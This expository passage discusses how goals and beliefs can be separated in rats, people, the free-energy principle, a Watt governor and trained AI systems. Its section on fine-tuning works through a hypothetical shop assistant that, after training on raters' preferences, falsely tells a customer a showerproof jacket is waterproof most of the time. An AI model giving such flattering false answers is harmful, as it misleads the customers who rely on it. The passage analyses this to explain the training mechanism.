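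Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to interval timing and to visuomotor rotation, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people learn to compensate. Researchers had classically explained both tasks with Bayesian theory. The results supported separate models of prior and cost in the timing task but not in the rotation task. Since Bayesian theory had fitted both tasks, good performance was poor evidence of how people did them.

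The positive result is stronger evidence than the negative one. Someone who learned the prior and the cost at the same speed would make no mistakes during the switch, because her product would stay at 1, and she would look just like Max.

*Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning* makes it more plausible that some movement tasks rely on something like a habit. In this experiment, people learned within a few trials where a hidden target tended to be. They reported each guess by moving their eyes either towards the place they chose or in the opposite direction. A belief about the target's location should work equally well for both kinds of report. But when the researchers switched the kind of report, performance fell close to that of a beginner, although the instructions had made clear that the target's location was the same. People also relied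 more on their own earlier guesses than on visual hints.

An experimenter can sometimes separate priors from costs without changing either. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) do this in a conference poster, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, by varying how uncertain people are about what they perceive. If the measurement in the timing example becomes noisier, so that it gets a weight of 0.2 and the prior gets 0.8, the person with the average of 800 answers 820 to an interval that feels like 900. The person with the average of 1,000 and the skewed scoring answers 880. Noise makes the prior matter more and leaves the effect of the scoring unchanged.

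This makes it easier to distinguish goals from beliefs using behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the two are functionally separate. A trial-and-error learner who had practised at both noise levels would also answer 820 in one case and 880 in the other.

### Spoiling the food

A rat might press a lever for food pellets because it wants the pellets and knows that the lever brings them, or simply because the sight of the lever triggers the pressing. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test to distinguish these explanations. The test, now called *outcome devaluation*, changes how much the food is worth to the rat without changing what the lever does.

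*Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to the food. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced food. This matters because if pressing still delivered the pellets, a rat could learn by trial and error to stop.

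Rats that had trained only moderately pressed the lever less once they disliked the pellets. They had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they must have combined two things they had learned on separate occasions. Experimenters usually compare them with a control group that goes through the same treatment with a different food. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, experimenters can also devalue the food by letting the rats eat their fill of it.

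After extensive training, the effect can disappear. Overtrained rats keep pressing for pellets they have come to dislike, as Max keeps leaving his umbrella at home. They haven't necessarily lost the goal, because a rat that refuses a pellet in its bowl while pressing the lever for another still stores the pellet's new value somewhere. That value just no longer controls the pressing.

Active inference can represent this with table E, which lists the agent's prior tendency to take each action. Suppose the rat gets food if and only if it presses. Before the devaluation, the rat's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food, and the devaluation reverses them. The softmax works as before, except that it also weights each action by its prior tendency.

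| Prior tendency to press | Presses before devaluation | Presses after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.92 |

If every press strengthens the tendency to press, an overtrained rat will end up in the last row. Its beliefs (matrix B) and goals (matrix C) are still as separate as they were at the start. Before the devaluation, the three rats would have been hard to tell apart.

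Researchers have also run the test on simulated agents. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing the lever and then entering the food magazine, and nothing for doing only one or doing them in the wrong order. After the devaluation, the food is worth −1. Reproducing the rats' behaviour has become a standard check for models that switch between habit and planning. A model that passes shows that combining the two could produce the effect, though other mechanisms might too.

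### Does practice always produce habits?

Rats do not always behave as the textbook account predicts. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, experimenters devalued the alcohol that rats worked for by letting them drink it beforehand. The rats still pressed much less for it after 50 training sessions, and again after at least 100, with no significant difference between the two tests. Some rats became less sensitive to devaluation over time, while others became more sensitive or stayed the same.

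*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports nearly the reverse of the usual order. Rats trained for 2 or 8 sessions were insensitive to the devaluation of their food, whereas rats trained for 16 were sensitive to it. So insensitivity can come before sensitivity, when the animal has not yet learned enough about what the lever does to use the food's value.

The evidence on people is also mixed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* lists replications in animals and humans. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe five failed experimental attempts to induce habits in people, and say that there is no body of human research comparable to that on overtrained rats.

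Weak devaluation can also make planned behaviour look like habit, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Suppose someone presses a button to get a snack. The snack is worth 5 to her before she eats her fill and 2 afterwards, and avoiding the effort of pressing is worth 1. She should keep pressing, because the snack is still worth more than the effort. An experimenter who expected her to stop would wrongly conclude that she was acting out of habit. Experimenters therefore need to check how far the value fell, as well as whether people press less.

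### Changed rewards and changed routes

Devaluation changes only an outcome's value. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared how well people adjust to changes in rewards and to changes in which states lead to which.

The experiment was designed with three kinds of learner in mind. Suppose a mouse can leave its nest by two tunnels. The left tunnel leads to a ditch and then to a barn, where the food is worth 10. The right tunnel leads to a wall and then to a pond, where the food is worth 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the left tunnel is worth 8.1 and the right one 0.81.

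A *model-free* mouse stores only those two values. A *model-based* mouse stores what each place is worth and where each step leads, and works out the values when it has to choose. In between is the *successor representation*, a matrix $M$ that records how often the mouse can expect to visit each place from where it is now, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

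where $R(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$. For the left tunnel, the entry for the barn is 0.81.

The experimenter now carries the mouse to the ditch and the wall and lets it run on from there, so it learns about a change without going through either tunnel. The mouse then has to choose again from the nest.

| What the mouse stores | After the food swaps places | After the two routes swap ends |
|---|---|---|
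| Values only (model-free) | Left, wrong | Left, wrong |
| Long-run visits and rewards (successor representation) | Right, correct | Left, wrong |
| Single steps and rewards (model-based) | Right, correct | Right, correct |

The mouse with the successor representation can put the new rewards into the formula immediately. But its matrix still places the barn at the end of the left tunnel, and the mouse won't correct this until it runs through the tunnel again.

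In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games with the same structure, in which sequences of three pictures led to different rewards. Each game then changed, but people saw the changed version only from the second picture onwards. They then said which first picture they now preferred. Momennejad and colleagues scored how far each person's preference had moved towards the first picture that had become better.

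Preferences moved more after the rewards changed than after the sequence changed (*t* = 2.89, *p* < 0.01). Both changes moved preferences far more than control games in which nothing changed (*t* = 10.14 and 9.05). People also took longest to answer after the sequence changed. A purely model-free or purely model-based learner would have performed the same in both conditions, and a pure successor representation would have failed completely when the sequence changed.

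Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine the successor representation with model-based planning. After the routes changed, a mouse that averaged the two equally would rate both tunnels at 4.46, so it would have noticed the change but would not yet prefer the correct tunnel.

Another possible explanation is that people learn new rewards faster than new transitions between states. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* reports a multi-stage version of the test with 130 low-risk drinkers, and also simulates a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After three exposures, this learner has adjusted 99.9 per cent of the way to new rewards but only 66 per cent of the way to new transitions. It would therefore also do better when the rewards change than when the transitions change, although it has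 no successor representation.

Momennejad and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation in their first experiment by checking that people learned the two kinds of change equally quickly. In their second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and they again adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. This experiment also included a condition called *policy revaluation*, in which a change in rewards alone changes the best route.

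Suppose the ditch has two exits, one to the barn and one to an orchard, and the mouse has always gone to the barn because the orchard was worth less. The orchard's entry in its matrix is 0 because the mouse never expects to go there. If the orchard's food rises to 20, the left tunnel should be worth 16.2, but the formula still gives 8.1. The routes haven't changed and the mouse knows the new reward, so the error comes from the matrix, which predicts where the mouse will go if it keeps acting on its old goals.

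The successor representation therefore keeps rewards separate from predictions, but the predictions depend on what the agent used to want. Its goals and beliefs are functionally more separate than in a store of values, but less so than in a full model. They were completely separate in the agent that preferred red in a blue world. People seem to separate them a good deal in the picture task, and may separate them very little when adjusting their hand to a rotated cursor.

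### What the records contain

All these experiments test whether one thing can change without another, but they can't settle whether those things are beliefs, desires or something else. Lithium chloride may only give a rat a new belief about the pellets, as the news about contaminated water did for the drinker, and leave its basic goals alone. Letting the rat eat its fill comes closer to changing what it wants, since the pellets are as nutritious as ever. But Clark could say that the rat's firm expectation of a full stomach has now come true, so it no longer drives the rat to the lever. Both sides of the dispute over desire can accept that devaluation separates the rat's knowledge of the lever from whatever makes pellets worth having.

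The experiments also don't show that an agent stores the kinds of numbers that decision theory uses. A rat could pass the devaluation test by ranking foods in order of preference and moving pellets to the bottom. The ranking wouldn't include how much better one food was than another, so it wouldn't be a utility function. The mouse's matrix isn't a table of probabilities either. If the mouse's journey never ended, each row would add up to 10 rather than 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, and the mouse would still pass the test in which the food swaps places.

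## Does the free-energy principle give every persisting system a goal?

The rats and people in these experiments showed what they valued by how they reacted when an experimenter changed a reward or a route. The free-energy principle seems to make such experiments unnecessary, because it describes anything that persists as minimising free energy. If minimising free energy amounts to pursuing preferences, then a rat, a cell and a stone all have preferences simply because they persist.

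### From lasting to preferring

The argument starts with an equation for how a system and its surroundings change over time:

$$\dot x=f(x)+\omega$$

Here $x$ is the complete state, $f(x)$ is the regular part of its motion, and $\omega$ stands for random fluctuations. Friston and colleagues start from this equation because the rest of physics is consistent with it. They then ask, "if things exist, what must they do?"

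Suppose a stone lies in the shade, where the air averages 15 degrees. Each minute the gap between its temperature and 15 shrinks by a tenth, while gusts of wind and patches of sunlight randomly warm or cool it. Whatever temperature it starts at, it ends up hovering around 15. The set of states a system keeps returning to is its *attractor*, and the long-run probability of each state is its *steady-state density*. Say the stone's steady-state density is a bell curve centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 2.

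The surprise of a state, $-\ln p(x)$, is lowest for the stone at 15 degrees and 2 nats higher at 19. For a system like this, the regular part of the motion always leads towards lower surprise:

$$f(x)=-\Gamma\,\frac{d}{dx}\big[-\ln p(x)\big]$$

Here $\Gamma$ measures the strength of the fluctuations and is 0.4 for the stone. At 19 degrees, the surprise rises by 1 nat per degree, so the formula gives cooling of 0.4 degrees a minute. That is also a tenth of the 4-degree difference. "The stone loses heat to the air" and "the stone reduces its surprise" therefore describe the same motion. (A system that also goes round in cycles, as a heartbeat does, needs a second term for movement between equally probable states.)

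The next step separates the thing from its surroundings with a *Markov blanket*, a term from statistics for a set of variables whose values, once known, make two other sets of variables independent. In Friston and colleagues' example of a cell, the blanket is the cell's surface, which they call its sensory states, and the filaments just beneath, which they call its active states. Someone who knew the complete state of the blanket could learn nothing more about the cell's interior by examining the fluid outside.

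For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Suppose that when the stone's surface is at 19 degrees, its core is most likely to be at 17 and the air averages 18. An observer who knows this can work out the probable air temperature from the core, and might say that a core at 17 degrees "believes" the air is at about 18. The steady-state density covers both internal and external states, so it can serve as the generative model. Recent versions of the theory define the belief as the exact conditional distribution over external states. Its variational free energy then equals the surprise, so a stone that lowers its surprise also lowers its free energy.

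So far, "likely" has only meant "frequent". Friston and colleagues move from frequency to goals when they write that the long-run distribution over sensory states "encodes preferences", because it is the prior in the generative model. The mathematician Lancelot Da Costa, who worked on the theory with Friston, makes the same step in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), writing that a thing that returns to its steady state after a disturbance looks as if it is bringing itself towards "a preferred set of states".

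The mouse's preferences were listed separately in matrix C, so it could prefer food with probability 0.9 while living in a field that had none. Under the free-energy principle, a single distribution gives both how often something happens and how much the system prefers it, so the two can never differ. This would mean that a man with a chronic cough prefers coughing. Similarly, someone who inferred the preferences of the agent on the slippery ice from its long-run behaviour would conclude that it preferred the hole, by 0.8 to 0.2, even if its designers had given it a preference for the Frisbee.

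Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. The preferences the principle assigns to a creature are a fair guide to what it wants only if it mostly gets what it needs.

### Moving the stone

If someone moves the stone to a sunny wall, where its temperature stays around 40 degrees, its steady-state density changes, and so does its "preferred" temperature. Before the move, the stone and a mouse both seemed to maintain a characteristic temperature, but on the sunny wall only the mouse would try to restore it, by looking for shade.

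A defender can correctly reply that the equation covers the stone together with its surroundings, so a stone on a wall is a new system with a new steady state. But then the mouse on the wall is a new system too, and the principle doesn't predict which preferences the mouse will keep after the move, which is what we would most want to know about its goals.

In a footnote, Friston and colleagues also say that the principle applies straightforwardly only where the internal states and the active states each outnumber the sensory ones, that is, to large things with "a nontrivial internal dynamics". This might exclude some very simple systems. But a stone has a great many internal states, and it could meet this condition if only a thin outer layer counts as sensory.

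### The Watt governor

The Watt governor is a harder case than the stone because it was built to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science in the 1990s. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that he used it as an example of a device that does its job without representing anything. A computer in its place might measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate how far to move the valve.

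Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, nevertheless describe the governor as an active inference agent. In the standard equations, the engine and governor settle at an arm angle $\psi_0$, measured from the vertical, and a spindle speed $n\omega_0$, where

$$\cos\psi_0=\frac{G}{k},\qquad (n\omega_0)^2=\frac{g}{l\cos\psi_0}$$

Here $G$ is the load on the engine, $k$ depends on how the arms control the steam, $l$ is the length of the arms and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If $G/k$ is 0.5 and the arms are 20 centimetres long, the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns about 95 times a minute.

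Baltieri and colleagues then give the governor a generative model:

$$\psi=x+z,\qquad x'=-\alpha(x-\psi_0)+w$$

The observation is the arm angle $\psi$, which depends on a hidden state of the engine, $x$. In the model, $x$ tends to return to $\psi_0$ at a rate $\alpha$, and $z$ and $w$ are noise. The governor's "belief" is its estimate of $x$. Once this estimate settles, it is a precision-weighted average of $\psi$ and $\psi_0$, like the hill walker's estimate of her temperature.

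Suppose the engine is running fast and the arms are at 65 degrees. With both noise precisions set to 1, the belief depends on $\alpha$ as follows.

| $\alpha$ | "Belief" about the angle | Prediction error left for action to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 60.05 | 4.95 |

With a small $\alpha$, the governor would accept what it observes and do almost nothing. Baltieri and colleagues make $\alpha$ very large, so the belief stays at 60 degrees whatever the arms do, and the only way to reduce the error is to move the valve. In the terms used earlier, the governor has an optimistic prior. Its action then follows

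$$\dot a\approx-\sin(\psi_0)\,\frac{k}{I}\,(\psi-\psi_0)$$

where $I$ is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. This matches the usual engineering equation for how the engine's speed changes near its settled state.

The "goal" and the "belief" (the expected angle) are both $\psi_0$, which depends on the load on the engine and the engineer's design. Baltieri and colleagues supply the rest of the model, including the noise, the value of $\alpha$ and the precision of the governor's observations, which they set to $k/I$ to make the equations match. In the model, doubling the flywheel's moment of inertia therefore halves the precision with which the governor "observes" its own arms, although a heavier flywheel doesn't make the arms hang any less accurately. They conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a "category mistake", because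 the model belongs to the observer. They add that an observer could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

The governor's "goal" also doesn't behave like a goal, because the angle it returns to depends partly on the disturbance it is supposed to resist. If someone connects more machinery and $G/k$ rises to 0.6, the arms settle at 53 degrees and the spindle at 86 turns a minute. The governor has limited the drop in speed, which is useful, but the engineer still wants 95 turns a minute.

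The machine has something like the thermostat's division between thermometer and dial. The length of the arms determines their angle at each speed, and the linkage determines the speed at which the engine settles. A linkage that produced 20 per cent more torque at every angle would raise the settled speed from 95 to 104 turns a minute at the original load, but the arms would still hang at 60 degrees at 95 turns. The active inference model does not capture this division because it puts the belief and the goal at the same angle.

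### Do only some things plan?

Some defenders of the principle reply that it doesn't treat all persisting things alike. Friston and colleagues call anything with a Markov blanket a "particle", whatever its size, and divide particles into kinds.

| Kind of particle | What defines it | What an observer can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states | Nobody outside can tell whether it infers anything |
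| Active | It has active states | Its inferences can show in what it does |
| Conservative | It is active, and random fluctuations in its own states are negligible | It looks as if it seeks preferred sensations and information |
| Strange | It is conservative, and its active states have no direct effect on its internal states | It looks as if it infers its own actions, and so plans |

Friston and colleagues define inert particles to rule out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. They allow a thermostat only a "weak sort of sentient behaviour" and reserve planning for strange particles. A strange particle finds out what it has done only through its senses, so it has to infer its own actions along with everything else. Their example is a fish that looks to an observer as if it is searching for food. They suggest that the fish believes the water is carrying it towards food, and that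 its movements make this belief true.

This classification improves on treating a stone and a fish alike, but it doesn't clearly separate planners from simple machines. In an idealised governor, the valve affects the arms only indirectly, by changing the engine's speed, which the spindle transmits to them. If the arms are the internal states and the valve is the active state, the governor meets the condition that defines a strange particle.

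A governor and a fish differ in their time horizons, and Friston and colleagues say they have been "deliberately vague" about the timescale. On their account, some conservative particles respond to disturbances by reflex, while others have a long horizon and can be curious. Whether a system plans depends heavily on its horizon, but having a Markov blanket doesn't determine how long that horizon is.

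Another reply distinguishes having desires from behaving as if one had them. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued that some terms in expected free energy play the role of desire, but this doesn't commit them to saying that everything the principle describes has desires in the same sense. A stone may behave as if it wanted to be at 15 degrees, while the mouse compares plans by how well their results match its preferences. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on facts about how the mouse works, which the principle doesn't supply.

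The most cautious answer is that the principle is a way of modelling systems and not a theory of minds. Friston and colleagues write that one can only say it "looks as if" a particle's internal states infer what is outside. If the principle shows no more than that, it gives no system a goal and can't be evidence that an agent's goals are really beliefs. But its defenders often use stronger language, and Friston and colleagues also present the theory as "a physics of sentience".

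### Does the mathematics work?

The principle could still be interesting as mathematics if its conclusions followed from its assumptions, but several researchers have found gaps in the reasoning. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies two different definitions of a Markov blanket in papers on the principle. In one, the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket. In the other, they are statistically independent given the blanket's present state. The paper proves by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

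The definitions can disagree when a device has a memory. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be warm or cold and rarely changes. A sensor reads it every hour and is right 80% of the time, and the device stores the previous hour's reading. The weather affects the stored reading only through the sensor. If the sensor now reads "cold", the weather is cold with probability 0.8. If the stored reading is also "cold", the probability rises to about 0.94, and if the stored reading is "warm", it falls to about 0.5. So the device's internal state carries information about the weather that the sensor's current state does not.

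Da Costa's thesis deals with this by defining the blanket over whole trajectories instead of momentary states. Anyone who knew both of the sensor's readings would learn nothing more from the device's memory. Da Costa adds that a system with a blanket over trajectories often has one over states too. This may always be true of sufficiently large and complicated systems, but that is still a conjecture and has been only partially demonstrated.

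Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the central lemma of the original theory. According to the lemma, a system can always be seen as descending the free energy of some distribution over external states that is determined by its internal states. Later versions avoid the problem by defining that distribution as the exact conditional one. The lemma then holds almost by definition, so we learn less from it about what the system is doing.

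The two definitions of a blanket also need a further condition, which rules out certain circular flows between the groups of states. Biehl and colleagues show that adding this condition to the first definition leaves the four groups in a chain:

$$\text{external}\leftrightarrow\text{sensory}\leftrightarrow\text{active}\leftrightarrow\text{internal}$$

Sensory states can then affect internal states only through active states, and active states can affect external states only through sensory states. Heat moves through a stone in this pattern, from the air to the surface, to the layer beneath and on to the core. The layer beneath the surface corresponds to the active states, but it would be odd to call it the stone's muscles. The pattern fits a mouse less well, because its eyes can send signals to its brain without going through its legs.

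*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) argues that the principle's conditions rarely hold. The paper studies the simplest systems that could satisfy the principle, with linear equations and weak connections, because their behavior can be calculated exactly. The requirements held only in "a very narrow space of parameters". The systems that met them had a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things, which affect their surroundings quite differently from the way their surroundings affect them.

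Aguilera and colleagues argue that even where the conditions hold, the free energy may be of little use for predicting what a particular system will do next. The principle describes the average change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. Suppose a stone's surface is at 15 degrees every morning, when its core is at 13 and warming by a degree an hour, and again every evening, when its core is at 17 and cooling by a degree an hour. The average change in the core when the surface is at 15 degrees is zero, even though the core's temperature is changing both times. Whether the core is warming or cooling depends on its history, which the average leaves out.

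They compare this with evolution. Animals in some population might, on average, act in ways that maximise the number of genes they pass on. We could predict little from that about what any one animal will do, and an animal that chose its actions by calculating its genetic fitness would probably behave very differently from any real one.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, 2022) accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the movement of a system's most likely state. But they argue that the critics misinterpreted the relation between surprise and variational free energy, especially where each has its minimum. They also say the exchange improved understanding of the theory, which has changed since the papers that Biehl and Aguilera examined. The newer versions that rely on trajectories are harder to refute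 with these counterexamples, but the problem of the man with the cough still applies to them, because it doesn't depend on any of the disputed steps.

None of this affects active inference agents that a designer builds to minimise free energy. Biehl and colleagues exempt these models from their objections because the models assume an agent from the start instead of trying to derive one from physics. The mouse with matrices A to D is one example.

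### Whose boundary, and whose model?

In statistics, a Markov blanket is part of a model and helps with calculations. Work on the free-energy principle often treats it as a real boundary, like a cell membrane, between an agent and its world. Jelle Bruineberg and his co-authors argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that writers on the principle conflate these two uses.

The goals that the principle assigns depend on where we draw a system's boundary. An observer might draw one Markov blanket around a mouse's paw, another around the mouse, and a third around the mouse and its nest. If all three qualify, the principle assigns preferences to each of them, and the mouse and nest together prefer the nest's usual temperature. We could say that only the mouse's blanket marks out a real agent, but we would need a reason beyond the principle itself for choosing it.

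*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a reply to Bruineberg and his co-authors, distinguishes between *being* a model and *having* one. A governor's arm angle follows its engine's speed, so to an observer the governor is a model of the engine. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them has a model, and this might allow it to imagine things that aren't happening or to act voluntarily. The reply also proposes that a scientist is justified in saying that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to predictions that nobody would have made without it.

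The hypothesis that a rat stores the value of its food separately passes this test, because it predicts the result of the devaluation experiments. For the governor, active inference reproduces an equation that engineers already had. A person who knew only the mechanics would predict everything the governor does.

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor set a stricter condition in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). To interpret a system's states as beliefs, an observer has to match each state with a probability distribution so that, whenever an input changes the state, the distribution changes as Bayes' rule requires. This rules out many interpretations.

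But even a stone can meet this condition under a suitable model. Suppose its core temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the surface temperature each minute. A Bayesian would update an estimate of a slowly drifting quantity from noisy readings in exactly this way, if the noise and drift were in the right proportion. So an observer can consistently treat the core's temperature as a belief about such a quantity. This interpretation doesn't give the stone a goal, because the estimate doesn't affect what the stone does.

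In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the principle's idea of persistence doesn't suit living things. A stone lasts because little happens to it. A mouse continually replaces the material it is made of, and needs food to do so. If it stops looking for grain, it dies, whereas a stone that stays at 40 degrees is still a stone. So the mouse has something at stake in what it does, which a description that starts from the fact that both last leaves out.

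## Do trained AI systems fuse goals with beliefs in this way?

Developers first train a large language model on text to give a probability to every possible next word. At that stage its probabilities behave like beliefs, because training changes them when they conflict with the text. The developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further to give the kinds of answer they want. Both kinds of training adjust the same network, so language models look like a case in which goals and beliefs have merged.

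### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

In a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores from the reward model. If this were the only objective, the optimal model would always give the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this *distribution collapse* and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

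Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a text, $r(x)$ its reward, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $\pi$ the fine-tuned model and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty. This is KL control with the starting model as the default, where soft actor-critic has a uniform default. The best possible fine-tuned model is

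$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether a jacket is waterproof. It is only showerproof. The starting model says so with probability 0.7 and answers "yes" with probability 0.3. The people who compared answers liked to hear "yes", so that answer has a reward of 1 and the truth has a reward of 0. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the probability of "yes" after fine-tuning is

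$$\frac{0.3\,e^{2}}{0.3\,e^{2}+0.7\,e^{0}}=\frac{2.217}{2.917}\approx0.76$$

and the probability of the truth is 0.24. With $\beta$ at 10, the model would say "yes" only 32 per cent of the time.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL divergence, not reward maximisation, explains why this recipe works. Reinforcement learning without the penalty makes a model's writing repetitive and less fluent. Another method, which minimises a different KL divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. These results are reasonable evidence about which objective to use, but not about what the network stores.

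It isn't obvious that the model now believes the jacket is waterproof. The 0.3 was a forecast of what people would write, but the 0.76 combines what the model learned from text with what the raters liked, so it is no longer a forecast. Nor can we tell from the number how much came from each. A model that had learned from the websites of less scrupulous shops might have said "yes" with probability 0.76 before any fine-tuning.

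### Getting the reward back out

Someone who has both the starting model and the fine-tuned one can separate the two contributions, at least on paper. The difference between the log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, gives back the gap between the rewards:

$$0.5\left[\ln\frac{0.76}{0.3}-\ln\frac{0.24}{0.7}\right]=1$$

This calculation works only if training has reached the optimum. If the developers had stopped when the model was saying "yes" 60 per cent of the time, it would give a gap of 0.63. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches some threshold. A developer who uses no penalty and stops at 0.76 has no $\beta$ to put into the formula, so the reward gap could be any positive number.

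The formula also doesn't describe how training reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues mention a finding that their account doesn't explain, which is that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. We would expect this for small changes to the model, because the reward grows with the size of the change and the divergence with its square, but it's less clear why the pattern should hold for larger changes.

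Even at the optimum, $Z$ differs from one question to the next. Suppose another customer asks to return a hat, and the starting model sends the returns form with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1.

| Question | Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Final probability | $\beta$ × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket | "Yes" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.465 |
| Jacket | The truth | 0.7 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.535 |
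| Hat | Sends the form | 0.9 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.045 |
| Hat | Refuses | 0.1 | 0 | 0.015 | −0.955 |

The two favoured answers have the same reward, but their values in the last column are 0.465 and 0.045. An observer can recover only the differences in reward between answers to the same question, just as an observer of a maximum-entropy agent can recover its rewards only up to an unknown constant for each state.

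The fine-tuned model doesn't need a copy of the reward model, and training doesn't require it to store the rewards as a list. The reward model is also an imperfect record of what people want. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people comparing answers agreed with one another only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

The equivalence is safer when a language model writes the whole text itself than when it also acts in the world. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states, but the proof assumes that the agent can match the target distribution exactly. An agent can't do this if the target also changes the odds of events outside its control. In the earlier gamble, for example, the Bayesian posterior assigns the risky action a probability above one half, whereas an agent that controls only its own choice does best on the penalised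 objective by nearly always playing safe.

### A game-playing agent

Agents built on active inference usually plan explicitly, which makes it easier to see where the goal comes in. *AXIOM* (2025) presents one that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, and learns how each type moves and what happens when objects meet. Its model also predicts the game's reward. To choose an action, the agent simulates many sequences of actions and scores each one by the reward it expects and the information it would gain. (As printed, the formula penalises information gain, but the accompanying text treats it as a bonus.)

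Its developers compared it with two strong reinforcement learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games of their own design. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game, and the developers repeated every run with ten random seeds. The table gives the average total reward for five of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
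| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |

AXIOM's average was higher than BBF's and DreamerV3's in six games, level with the better of the two in two games, and lower than both in Drive and Cross. These results don't support the paper's claim that AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game. AXIOM was also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

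The last column shows that the developers could remove the agent's curiosity from the planner without changing the rest of the design. The average reward was higher without curiosity in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. According to the paper, curiosity sometimes led the agent into informative situations where it lost points. AXIOM's advantage therefore probably comes more from its model of objects than from the information-seeking term that distinguishes active inference.

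In another test, the developers changed the colours of the objects halfway through a game. AXIOM treated them as new types, did slightly worse for a while, and recovered as it learned how they behaved. It had to revise its beliefs about the objects, but its planner went on scoring plans by expected reward. The developers didn't also test the separation by reversing the reward and leaving the objects unchanged. AXIOM learns which events earn points in the same way as it learns how balls bounce, so part of what we might call its goal is in its model of the world.

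### Predictors that change the world

AXIOM's developers gave it a goal. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have asked whether a predictor could acquire goals that nobody gave it. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe language models as unusual active inference agents. Language models and active inference agents both have a generative model that a learning process changes to reduce prediction error. Language models can also affect the world, since people publish their text, follow their advice and feed their output into other software.

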